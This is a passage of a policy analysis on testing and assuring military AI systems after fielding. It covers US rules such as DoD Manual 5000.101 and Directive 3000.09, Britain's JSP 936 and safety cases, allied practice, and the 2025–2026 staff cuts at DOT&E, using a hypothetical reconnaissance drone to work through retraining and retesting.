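| How many flagged objects are real? | A good estimate, if analysts check a random sample against another source | Little, unless no other source exists |
| How many targets does the system miss? | An estimate for visible targets, from audits of unflagged scenes | Recall for hidden targets, using vehicles at known positions |
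| Has performance changed? | An early warning, such as more rejected labels | The cause, by varying one condition at a time |
| Is a new model better? | Yes or no for current conditions, from silent running | Its performance with operators who can see its labels |
| Will it work in a new theater? | Very little before units go there | Trials with local terrain, weather and likely decoys |
| Do operators catch its mistakes? | Very little from approvals alone | The share of planted errors that they reject |

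Adding more field data does not solve the problems in the right-hand column. Evaluators cannot tell from a million unchecked approvals how many were wrong, and pooling the data statistically, as was done for the Stryker, would make the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate. They can learn more from a few hundred checked cases, provided they chose the cases at random or controlled the conditions.

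DOT&E's March 2026 plans are to use data from early operational use and work with industry on building diagnostics into software, while continuing to support designed experiments. For Maven, the diagnostics would have to record which model version produced each label, whether an operator looked at the underlying image, and when a unit switched the model off.

Operators at Scarlet Dragon could see that an algorithm was failing and stopped using it without a formal test. Turning a retrained version back on requires better evidence, because a model that has stopped making obvious mistakes may just be flagging fewer objects. A trial against vehicles at known positions, in the weather where the algorithm had failed, would show whether the retrained version could find them.

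## The Pentagon's 2024 manual for testing AI, and who decides after fielding

The soldiers at Scarlet Dragon switched off failing algorithms on their own judgment, but the Pentagon also has formal rules for fielded models that get worse. The main ones are in *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which DOT&E issued in December 2024. The manual covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, however the Pentagon buys them, and requires testing to continue while troops use the system. It is fairly specific about what a program has to prepare, but much vaguer about who decides what to do when something goes wrong.

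### What a program has to prepare

The manual adds to the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which sets the rules for operational testing in general. Together they call for several things once a system is in service:

- Monitoring plan: the test strategy has to explain how the program will spot changes in the design or the surroundings that may call for more testing.
- Trigger criteria: the program manager works out with the testers what will set off a new evaluation. The instruction gives the passage of time and a change of mission as examples, and asks for criteria that are "clear and quantifiable".
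- Drift detection: testers must make it possible to detect drift in the data promptly.
- Withheld test set: the test agency has to keep one for its own tests.
- Way back: testers must support tools such as automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

Developers train a model on one set of data and tune it on a second. They share a third with the testers so that both sides measure performance in the same way. A fourth set is withheld from the developers and must not share any examples with the other three. It must include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and some of it may be synthetic.

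Under the manual, test agencies "must" withhold test data, but adding to the withheld set is only one of the things that testing "may include". Although the test strategy has to describe how the program will maintain the set, a program could probably satisfy the manual in 2028 with only images from 2024.

Another weak point is that the program manager, whose system is being tested, appoints the "trusted agent" who helps the testers choose and maintain the test data.

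Neither document gives an error rate, a number of test examples or a maximum time between tests. This is defensible, because a 5 percent error rate may be acceptable in software that sorts photographs of spare parts and unacceptable in software that picks targets. But it means that a fielded system is protected only to the extent that its own program's criteria are strict.

### No procedures for generative AI

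The manual focuses on supervised learning, or training on labeled examples, which is how engineers built the drone's target-recognition model. It excludes generative AI, such as large language models, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. DOT&E promised to update the manual when test procedures for these kinds of AI matured. It had not done so by July 2026, according to the Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*.

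Maven's image-recognition models therefore fall within the manual's scope, but the language models that summarize intelligence and suggest courses of action do not. The general instruction still applies to systems that contain language models, and the software rules of September 2026 require benchmarks and continuous monitoring for AI. However, testers lack an agreed method for evaluating language models. Recall has a clear meaning for a model that should find 400 vehicles, but for a summary of 200 intelligence reports, testers first have to agree on which facts it should have included. DOT&E had good reason to be cautious in 2024, but the military has since used language models in a war.

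Both documents also show signs of haste. The manual tells testers to plan for "hallucinations", a term mostly used for errors by generative models, which the manual excludes. The instruction refers testers of AI systems to a Manual 5000.97, which does not appear on the official list.

### One retraining, from first warning to release

Suppose the Army's reconnaissance drone has spent a year in the desert, where operators reject about 5 percent of its labels. Before fielding, the program manager and the Army's test agency agreed to evaluate the drone again every year and whenever operators rejected more than 40 labels in a batch of 500. If the true rejection rate stays at 5 percent, about one batch in 600 will exceed 40 rejections by chance. If the rate doubles, more than nine batches in ten will exceed 40.

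In January a unit takes the drone to a forest under snow, and its operators reject 52 of the first 500 labels. The operators notice the problem first, and the software counts their rejections. Neither document names the person who must watch this count, so the monitoring plan needs to name one. Like Maven's logs, the count leaves out missed targets, and it will stay low if operators stop checking. The yearly evaluation is a cruder safeguard, but it takes place even if nobody has noticed a problem. If the Army had also made a move to new terrain a trigger for testing, testing might have begun before the unit relied on the drone.

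Anyone can tell that the drone has met a trigger, because 52 is more than 40. If the criterion had been "a substantial change in the environment", somebody would have had to decide whether snow qualified. Neither document assigns that decision to anyone. It would probably fall to the program manager, who develops the criteria with the testers and would also have to pay for the test.

Going back to an earlier version of the model would probably not help, because the surroundings changed and the model did not. The unit can switch to a safer mode, in which operators check every label against the video, while engineers collect images from the forest and retrain the model. Training involves chance, so the same images can produce a different model each time, which testers have to take into account. Engineers may then compress the model to fit the drone's small computer. Compression can reduce accuracy,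 so the test agency needs to test the compressed version.

The agency's withheld images mostly show deserts, so it has to add snow scenes, which are scarce and which the engineers also want for training. Under a literal reading of the ban on shared examples, engineers could still train on one video frame of a truck while the agency tested on the next, nearly identical frame. The agency would do better to divide the images by flight or by vehicle. Suppose it ends up with 200 scenes of each kind, each containing one vehicle.

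| Correct labels | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | 188 of 200 (94%) | 176 of 200 (88%) |
| Snow | 112 of 200 (56%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| All scenes | 300 of 400 (75%) | 346 of 400 (86.5%) |

The retrained model has the better overall score, but that score doesn't show that it performs worse than the old model in the desert. Test plans have to describe how performance has changed since earlier tests, so the agency should report the decline. The Army should probably give the new model only to units in the snow. It would then have to keep track of two versions and make sure that a unit returning to the desert switched back.

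These results are for the model alone. The Department of Defense manual also requires testers to evaluate the model together with the drone and its operators, so the agency plans a follow-on test on a snow-covered range. If the drone is on DOT&E's oversight list, DOT&E must approve the plan, which it normally receives at least 30 days before the test. If the Army released a new model every four weeks, the agency would have to submit each plan before the previous model was released. DOT&E and the Army can agree on a shorter period, and one plan might cover a series of releases.

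The agency then sends its report to the Army's chief of staff, the program manager and, if the drone is on the list, DOT&E. It is not required to send the report to the commander whose unit is flying the drone, so somebody has to pass the findings on, which may not happen. Before the 2003 war, the findings of Patriot's operational tests did not reach its crews' training. DOT&E's own reports go to more people, including Congress, but they support acquisition and fielding decisions, and it is unclear whether releasing a retrained model counts as such a decision.

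The only firm condition the Department of Defense instruction sets for upgrades is a certificate that the system can exchange information properly with other systems. Neither document requires a retrained model to reach a stated level of accuracy before release. The closest provision allows testing to include repeated rounds of training until the model meets its required performance.

### Guidebooks and a claims-based framework

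The Pentagon's developmental testers received separate guidance in 2025. Defense Acquisition University lists a January guidebook on software that developers build, secure and deliver through automated tools, and a February guidebook on AI-enabled systems. The guidebook on autonomous systems is also from 2025. Unlike manuals, guidebooks are not binding, but they may have more influence on daily work because developers try out many retrained models that never reach an operational test.

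A program can carry out every recommended test without establishing whether the results justify using the system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, published by Ariel Kapusta and colleagues in April 2025, proposes a way to connect test results to that judgment. Assurance means justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. Under this claims-based framework, a program makes claims about the system and supports each one with evidence. The framework is designed for every acquisition route and for the whole of a system's life.

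For the retrained drone, the main claim might be that units in snowy forests can safely use it to find targets for artillery. That claim could depend on narrower ones:

- The model correctly labels at least 80 percent of visible vehicles in snow. The evidence is the agency's test on withheld images.
- Operators reject most wrong labels. The evidence is a field trial with deliberately planted errors.
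- A unit can restore the old model within an hour. The evidence is a timed drill.

This structure suits testing throughout a system's life because it shows what to retest after a change. If the enemy starts using netting, the first claim loses its support, but the timed drill remains valid. If experienced operators leave, the second claim needs a new trial. The structure also shows where evidence is weak. The model labeled 170 of 200 snow scenes correctly, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 79 to 90 percent, so the first claim is not quite established.

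However, the program's own staff usually write the argument, and a tidy list of claims can make an optimistic case look rigorous. Someone outside the program has to check for missing claims, such as one about false alarms near villages. The framework also cannot determine how much risk is acceptable.

### When the model controls a weapon

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has stricter rules for weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find and rank possible targets, but an operator selects them.

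The directive exempts unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the reconnaissance drone, even though artillery may fire at whatever the drone finds. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the Pentagon would need a new definition to treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system.

Suppose the Army puts the same model into an attack drone that chooses its own targets. After the initial operational test, every change to the drone must go through appropriate testing to make sure critical safety features still work. This rule applies regardless of how the Army bought the drone or whether it is on DOT&E's oversight list.

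Testers also have to look for new operating states, such as a mode in which the drone circles and waits. If engineers change how the drone moves between states, for example by letting it go straight from searching to attacking, DOT&E can call for a new operational test of the whole system. After retraining, the drone might still search, track and attack in the same order but attack trucks that it used to ignore. The general rule on changes covers this case, but someone still has to decide how much testing is "appropriate".

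Most weapons of this kind also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision are exempt if they aim at objects rather than people. The exemption would probably cover Patriot.

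A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. The Army would probably need a new review to retrain the attack drone for snowy forests if officials had approved it only for deserts, but might not if they had approved it for all terrain. Programs therefore have a reason to ask for broad approval at the start. A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a change is large enough to require a new review, but only when a service asks. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

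It is hard to judge how well the review works. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet required the review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has remained largely unwilling to discuss how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

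The rules may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The deadline passed on September 3 without a widely reported new version. Congress may also change the rules, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers one set of proposals. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the annual defense bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

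### Who can demand data, order a test or stop a system

Authority over a fielded system is divided among several officials. Two of them have had little part in the earlier cases.

The Chief Digital and AI Office kept its name in 2026. Since August 2025 it has belonged to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also oversees developmental testing. Its legal basis is section 238 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. The office issues guidance on testing AI, and Directive 3000.09 makes it responsible for monitoring AI in autonomous weapons and advising the Secretary of Defense. It also runs Maven Smart System, so it evaluates one of its own products.

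An authorizing official decides whether a system's cybersecurity risk is low enough for it to run on a military network. The official acts under DoD Instruction 8510.01, though the Pentagon announced a replacement for the underlying framework in September 2025. The official can refuse permission, attach conditions, or withdraw permission from a system already in use.

| Who | Basis | Demand data? | Order a test? | Restrict or withdraw the system? |
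|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program manager | Instruction 5000.98 and Manual 5000.101 | Yes, as far as the contract allows | Yes, and has to fund it | Can hold back or replace a version, but does not command the units using it |
| Operational test agency | Instruction 5000.98 and Manual 5000.101 | Yes, through the program manager | Plans and runs tests, but depends on the program for money | No |
| DOT&E | Title 10, section 139, and Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Yes, after changes to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons; otherwise it mainly approves or rejects plans | No, but it can report to the Secretary and Congress |
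| Chief Digital and AI Office | Section 238 and Directive 3000.09 | The testing rules give it no explicit power | Only for systems it runs | Only for systems it runs |
| Authorizing official | Instruction 8510.01 | Yes, about security | Yes, a security assessment | Yes, by withdrawing permission to operate |
| Combat commander | Title 10, section 164, and Directive 3000.09 | Yes, from units under command | Can hold trials and exercises, but not order the test agency to act | Yes, immediately, for units under command |

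The people with the best evidence about the system's accuracy cannot stop it. The authorizing official can stop it for security reasons, but a model that mistakes snow-covered tanks for rocks may still be secure. The commander can stop it for any reason, but sees it used in only one theater and may never receive the test report.

DOT&E has more power to order tests of changed weapons than it did in 1997, when service officials argued that it could not independently require a follow-on test. But such an order may achieve little. A year after DOT&E directed more stealth measurements of the F-35, testers had not made any.

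Directive 3000.09 requires commanders to use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their testing, certification and approval. Commanders can always restrict a weapon's use further, but they cannot use it in combat outside the limits of its approval, even when the need is great.

The contractor's engineers know the model best, so they may be the first to discover a fault. But under NSPM-11, a contractor may not disable, degrade or modify a fielded government AI system without federal approval, according to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026). This prevents a contractor from switching off a weapon during a war because of a policy dispute. It also means that a contractor who finds a dangerous error needs approval to restore the previous version, so the government needs an official who can approve a rollback within hours.

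### Who should decide

The case for program control is that only the program manager has the money, the contract and the engineers needed to fix a model. A tester can show that it fails in snow, and a commander can order operators to check its labels, but neither can retrain it. Sole responsibility may have helped the Patriot project office correct the clock error quickly in 1991. The Pentagon has recently concentrated control over drones further. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems.

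The program manager would also have a conflict of interest in judging whether the program's own product had failed. A numerical trigger reduces this conflict, but the manager still helps choose the number and can press for a lenient one.

Independent testers would be better placed to make that judgment, because they gain nothing from keeping a faulty release on schedule. Congress created DOT&E for this reason, which applies to later versions of a model as much as to the first. Independence also protects the withheld test set. If people who need a good score control the set, they will be tempted, perhaps without noticing, to drop the hardest images as unrealistic.

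Giving testers a veto over fielded systems would be harder to justify. DOT&E and the test agencies do not know what a unit would lose that day if its drone were grounded. DOT&E has also had a smaller staff since 2025, and a program that releases models every month could spend much of its time waiting for a decision.

Commanders know how their unit would perform without the model. Suppose soldiers in the forest can identify 40 percent of enemy vehicles without it and 56 percent with it. The model fails the Army's standards, but the unit is still better off with it, provided that false alarms do not lead to strikes on the wrong targets. Commanders can also act within minutes, and they bear the responsibility. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the updated directive is supposed to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command.

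But the commander in this example would need to know both percentages, and finding them requires a test. Quick decisions can also create new dangers, as the order to keep Patriot launchers on standby did in 2003.

Britain deals with part of this problem by naming senior officers who are accountable for AI. In the US system, the most useful change may be to let the operational test agency decide whether a system has met a trigger. Commanders would still control the system's use, and the program manager would still be responsible for repairing it.

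To help enforce that decision, the Pentagon could impose an automatic restriction. Once the drone passed the limit of 40 rejections, operators would have to check every label until the agency had tested a corrected version. A commander could override the restriction in an emergency, but would have to record the reason. The unit would keep its drone, and units' complaints about the extra work would give the program manager a strong reason to pay for the test quickly.

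## Britain's JSP 936 and allied rules for assurance through life

Britain requires every part of its defense ministry to name a senior officer who answers for its use of AI. The rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936 (Joint Service Publication 936). The ministry published Part 1, the binding directive, in November 2024. Staff must apply it from before the first concept until disposal, the same period a continuum of testing is meant to cover. The directive also applies to large language models, which the Pentagon's 2024 manual excludes, but not to office tools whose output carries little risk.

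### Duties from concept to disposal

JSP 936 sets requirements for planning, design, data and model development, verification and validation, integration, use and modification, but does not prescribe one sequence for this work. It describes one common cycle, MLOps, in which engineers train a model, verify it, release it, monitor it in use and collect data for the next round. The ministry regards this monitoring as continual validation. It also warns that fast cycles can let faults accumulate, because engineers write the next release while still testing and monitoring earlier ones.

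Suppose the British Army bought the reconnaissance drone. Its main duties after fielding would be:

- Operating conditions: the project must define the operational design domain, the conditions in which it has shown that the model works. Somebody must then monitor the surroundings to make sure the drone stays within them. A move from desert to snow would be an obvious breach.
- Performance: somebody must monitor how well the model does "at an appropriate rate". When the output supports an important or risky decision, an expert should check it as well.
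- Change: after retraining, testers must check old behavior as well as new. The project must also keep a set of verification data, for a separate team to use, apart from the data on which developers train and test.
- Withdrawal: if the drone behaves outside acceptable bounds, the Army must stop using it until someone has reviewed it "at the appropriate level".

JSP 936 Part 1 gives little attention to retirement. Plans typically cover obsolete hardware, software and data, but Part 1 has no procedure for retiring a model, for example by removing old copies from units' computers.

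The withdrawal rule is firmer than the Pentagon manual's call for rollback tools, but it sets no error rate either. Each project has to decide what "acceptable" and "appropriate" mean.

### Approval and accountability

Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its impact. Reliability is one of the ministry's ethical principles, so test results affect the rating. The rating determines who has to approve the project.

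| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent under secretary, a senior civil servant, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A central body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or organization concerned |

The rating is based on residual risk, the risk that remains if the project's safeguards work as intended. A team that relies on operators to catch wrong labels can therefore claim a lower rating and seek approval from less senior people. If the operators later stop checking, the risk rises above the approved level. The ministry requires teams to manage risk throughout a system's life, but they can revise the rating only after somebody notices the change.

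The named officer is called a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When a system passes from its developers to a service, the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. Each organization's executive board must send the second permanent under secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, supported by auditable evidence. Seventeen organizations, including the Army and the Oil and Pipeline Agency, had appointed officers by October 2025, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

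These officers have a narrower job than their title suggests. They make sure that their organization has the right processes, but they do not test or certify systems, and they are not responsible for the assurance or deployment of any particular one. Under JSP 936, "risk owners" judge whether the evidence is good enough. Responsibility for the process is clearer in Britain than in the United States, where authority over a fielded system is split among several officials. But Part 1 of JSP 936 does not name the person who must order a failing model out of use.

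### How a safety case works

British engineers used safety cases to keep evidence up to date long before JSP 936. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The Ministry of Defence applies the method to military equipment through Defence Standard 00-056. Under JSP 936, projects must analyze any safety risks that AI adds and include them in the system's wider safety case.

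An assurance case, the more general form, connects claims to evidence through an argument. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) stresses the argument, because testers collect evidence from one version of a system under particular conditions. Test reports give only the appearance of assurance unless somebody explains why the results should also hold for the version that units will use.

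Suppose the drone will fly over open country in daylight and pass targets to the artillery. A short case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Evidence for the original model | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: no more than 2% of the civilian vehicles the drone films reach the artillery as targets | The two supporting claims | Unsupported |
| Accuracy claim: the model labels no more than 5% of civilian vehicles as military | 6 errors on 300 withheld images | Fails, because the evidence is about the old model |
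| Operator claim: operators reject at least 70% of those wrong labels | They rejected 80 of 100 planted errors | Seems to stand, but needs checking |

Multiplying the two limits gives the combined limit. If the model mislabels 5 percent of civilian vehicles and operators miss 30 percent of those errors, 1.5 percent of civilian vehicles are mislabelled without an operator noticing. Each test result supports its claim with at least 95 percent confidence.

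Engineers then retrain the model to recognize a new enemy vehicle. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, treats an argument as valid only if valid evidence supports every claim. Because the earlier test used the old model, the accuracy claim no longer passes, and neither does the top claim. Suppose testers repeat the image test and the new model mislabels 18 of 300 vehicles, or 6 percent. The best estimate is that 1.8 percent of civilian vehicles would get through (0.06 × 0.30), which is still within the limit. But the true error rate could be nearly 9 percent, in which case about 2.6 percent would get through.

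The operator claim is easier to overlook because nobody has retrained the operators. But the mistakes they saw in the trial were the kinds the old model made. If the new model confuses pickups with a similar-looking military truck, its errors may be harder to spot. Operators who caught only 60 percent of them would miss errors on 2.4 percent of civilian vehicles, even at the measured error rate of 6 percent.

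*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes updates that need only a local recheck from changes that undo several claims at once. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a method that identifies which parts of an assurance case an update affects and uses cost to help decide which evidence to renew first. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing each version with the last and attaching dates and version numbers to all evidence. That would at least stop a project from quietly reusing the old model's 300 images as evidence about the new one.

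Britain's Military Aviation Authority recommends in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) that early users of machine learning in aircraft train a model and then leave it fixed. It considers systems that adapt during use very hard to certify. It also suggests conventional software monitors to keep the system's behavior within limits. Leaving the model fixed helps keep the evidence about it valid, but operating conditions can still change, for example with snow or new decoys. The regulator therefore expects continued monitoring for "counter-evidence", meaning signs that a system is less safe than its safety case claims.

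### How far Britain applies its rules

When the ministry published JSP 936, it called the directive an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. Eleven months later, *Laying the Groundwork* said implementation was at a "formative stage". In their statements, all the senior officers identified a shortage of qualified people, which the UK Ministry of Defence called the most significant challenge. The report does not name any AI system or give any test results, so it offers no evidence that anyone has retested or withdrawn a fielded model because of the directive. Money may also be a problem, as the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record a warning that responsible AI "is not free", at a meeting where the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency presented their early work on the rules.

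ASGARD, the British Army's program for finding and striking targets faster, is the most prominent system to which the rules should apply. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that 26 suppliers are under contract to provide AI decision support for it through a £900 million framework. The terms of those contracts could matter a great deal after fielding, because the Army can retest a model itself if it has the model and suitable data, but may depend on the supplier to retrain it. Under the directive, contracts only "should consider" long-term access to data, algorithms and models.

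In October 2025 the defense minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that AI from outside suppliers must provide the same level of assurance as AI developed within the Ministry of Defence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), a record of parliamentary answers.

Staff have several guides to help them apply the directive. The ministry refers them to a short "Biscuit Book" on assurance from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, its research arm. The ministry warns that without proper assurance, staff may use a system before it is safe or wait so long that they lose its benefits. JSP 936 Part 2 contains a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, but *Supporting Resources*, a page for defense AI teams, notes that the ministry has not published it. In 2026 the Defence AI Centre added a handbook for practitioners. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook broadly follows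 the life cycle of an AI system and stresses that risks change over time, so teams must manage them continuously.

The centre also compares suppliers' models directly. Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, lists a September 2026 competition for swarm-control software in which suppliers' models are scored on a common dataset. The scores should help the ministry choose a better product, but they are produced before purchase and will go out of date like any other test result.

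Outside scrutiny has been limited. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) found a gap between the ministry's rhetoric on AI and the reality. But the committee chose not to examine safety and accountability because a House of Lords committee had covered autonomous weapons in December 2023, almost a year before the ministry published JSP 936.

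Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed JSP 936 in June 2026 and identified eight areas where it is hard to apply, including judging whether evidence and arguments are adequate. They concluded that the framework is a sound foundation but needs better methods, guidance and skills, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Cockburn and Farrow analyzed the text of the requirements, which can reveal gaps but not how often projects comply.

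The evidence on compliance with one small requirement of JSP 936 is discouraging. Staff must label documents and images made with the AI tools the directive covers. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. The requirement concerns paperwork, not weapons, and some office tools are exempt. Still, a labeling rule is much easier to check than a duty to monitor a model at an appropriate rate. The ministry had promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

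### What allies require, and whether they accept each other's tests

Allies depend on one another's systems, including those they have not tested themselves. In 2003, an American Patriot battery misclassified a British Tornado aircraft and shot it down, killing its crew.

NATO members agreed in 2021 on principles for the responsible use of AI. These call for testing and assurance throughout a system's life, and for the ability to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. They do not name anyone who must act, since most of the forces belong to individual countries. NATO's review board for data and AI began work on a certification standard in February 2023 and expected to finish that year. JSP 936 still described the standard as under development in November 2024.

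Australia's best-known public documents are less specific than JSP 936. In a 2019 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the Australian government described a series of controls, from design and testing to evaluation after an operation. Commanders and other officials share responsibility for these controls. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a 2021 report by Australian defense scientists, offers a checklist, a risk matrix and, for larger programs, an assurance plan. The report is advisory and does not require anyone to retest a changed model.

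The United States requires a monitoring plan and triggers for new tests. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, the American proposal for linking claims to evidence, has a separate phase for maintaining assurance during operations. Britain, Australia and the United States have also endorsed a legally non-binding 2023 political declaration on military AI. It calls for testing across the life cycle and for checks that systems that keep updating have not lost critical safety features.

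None of these documents requires a country to accept an ally's test results. Under JSP 936, the British senior officer, usually through a delegate, must be satisfied that foreign AI or data meets British policy, and must have a statement of ethical assurance for it. British teams can count an ally's results as evidence, but not as conclusive proof. If the supplier's evidence falls short, they may have to do extra work to fill the gap.

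There are good reasons to be cautious about relying on an ally's test results. If the US Army tested a drone in the desert with its own operators, the results would be of little help in predicting how British operators would use it in a Norwegian winter. The British Army would also need to know which version the Americans had tested. Secrecy and export controls can prevent Britain from getting the raw data or the right to modify the model. NATO countries have an agreement on accepting one another's government quality checks at factories, but checking that a product meets its contract is simpler than predicting how a trained model will behave in a new place.

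Britain joined the operational test team for the F-35 and helped to produce the evidence. Joint testing is more expensive than reading an ally's report, but it lets each country ensure that the trials cover its own needs. The Defence Committee urged Britain and its allies to develop shared standards and practices where appropriate, and saw AUKUS, the security partnership with Australia and the United States, as a major opportunity for joint work on AI.

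In August 2026 Britain gained access to Ukrainian AI laboratories, where it can train military models on battlefield data, and in September it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes both deals and calls for mandatory testing and more openness about how Britain carries out its plans. Ukrainian footage is more realistic than anything from a British test range, but JSP 936 requires British teams to be able to trace the data back to the point of collection. They would still need separate evidence for other theaters. They would also have to find out how Ukrainian analysts identified each vehicle, because labeling errors would affect both training and tests.

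### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

Critics of safety cases object that the people who write them start by claiming a system is safe and then look for evidence to support the claim. A British example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the ministry had finished by 2005. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. People had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

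A long record of use could encourage the same assumption about AI if a safety case cites a million unchecked detections as evidence.

Supporters of safety cases reply that independent challenge can correct this bias. The challenger looks for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a way to describe and manage them. In the drone example, a challenger might ask whether the 300 images included civilian pickups painted green, or whether operators knew about the planted errors. If they knew, they were probably more alert than they would be after months of routine flights.

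However, the Nimrod safety case already had an independent adviser, the defense company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had not done its job properly. After his review, the government set up the Military Aviation Authority as a regulator separate from the teams that buy and operate aircraft. A regulator whose agreement a project needs is in a stronger position than an adviser the project pays to comment.

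Independent reviewers also need a standard to apply. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that specialists found it hard to agree on objective criteria for accepting an assurance case. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case. Auditors need expertise in both safety and data science, and Britain's senior officers already report a shortage of qualified people. JSP 936 requires verification data to be kept separate but only recommends an independent ethics check for large or risky projects.

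The reply is therefore convincing only if challengers can see more than the finished argument, because otherwise they cannot tell what it leaves out. For the drone, they would need the test images, the records of the operator trial and units' logs of rejected labels. They would also need the authority to hold back a retrained model until the project team had answered their questions.

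## The Pentagon reforms of 2025 and 2026, and the charge that troops become the testers

Between May 2025 and January 2026, DOT&E, the Pentagon's main independent check on weapon tests, lost about half its authorized civilian posts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to buy weapons faster and to give troops new AI models within 30 days of public release. His AI strategy relies heavily on field experiments to show what works. Critics fear that troops will now discover faults that testers used to find.

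### The cuts to DOT&E

Hegseth ordered the cuts on May 27, 2025. He wrote that a review had found that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office slowed delivery of the best systems to troops, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. The order also ended the office's contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

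In June 2026 GAO published the number of authorized civilian posts in each part of the office.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
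| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Both news reports give 126 posts before the order, while the table gives 89, perhaps because it omits directorates that DOT&E abolished. The cyber program has recovered nearly all its posts, but the land area, which would probably oversee a reconnaissance drone for the Army, has gone from 19 to 5. The office also lost its senior deputy directors, who had ranked roughly with two-star generals in dealings with the services. Less senior staff took over the deputies' work on top of their own.

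DOT&E oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. The number had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. DOT&E removed some programs because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. The list shrank by about a third, but the number of posts fell by half. Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programs, or programs in fields they did not know well. They warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls".

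GAO identified a risk but reported no case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that DOT&E had missed. That is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer testers will also document fewer faults.

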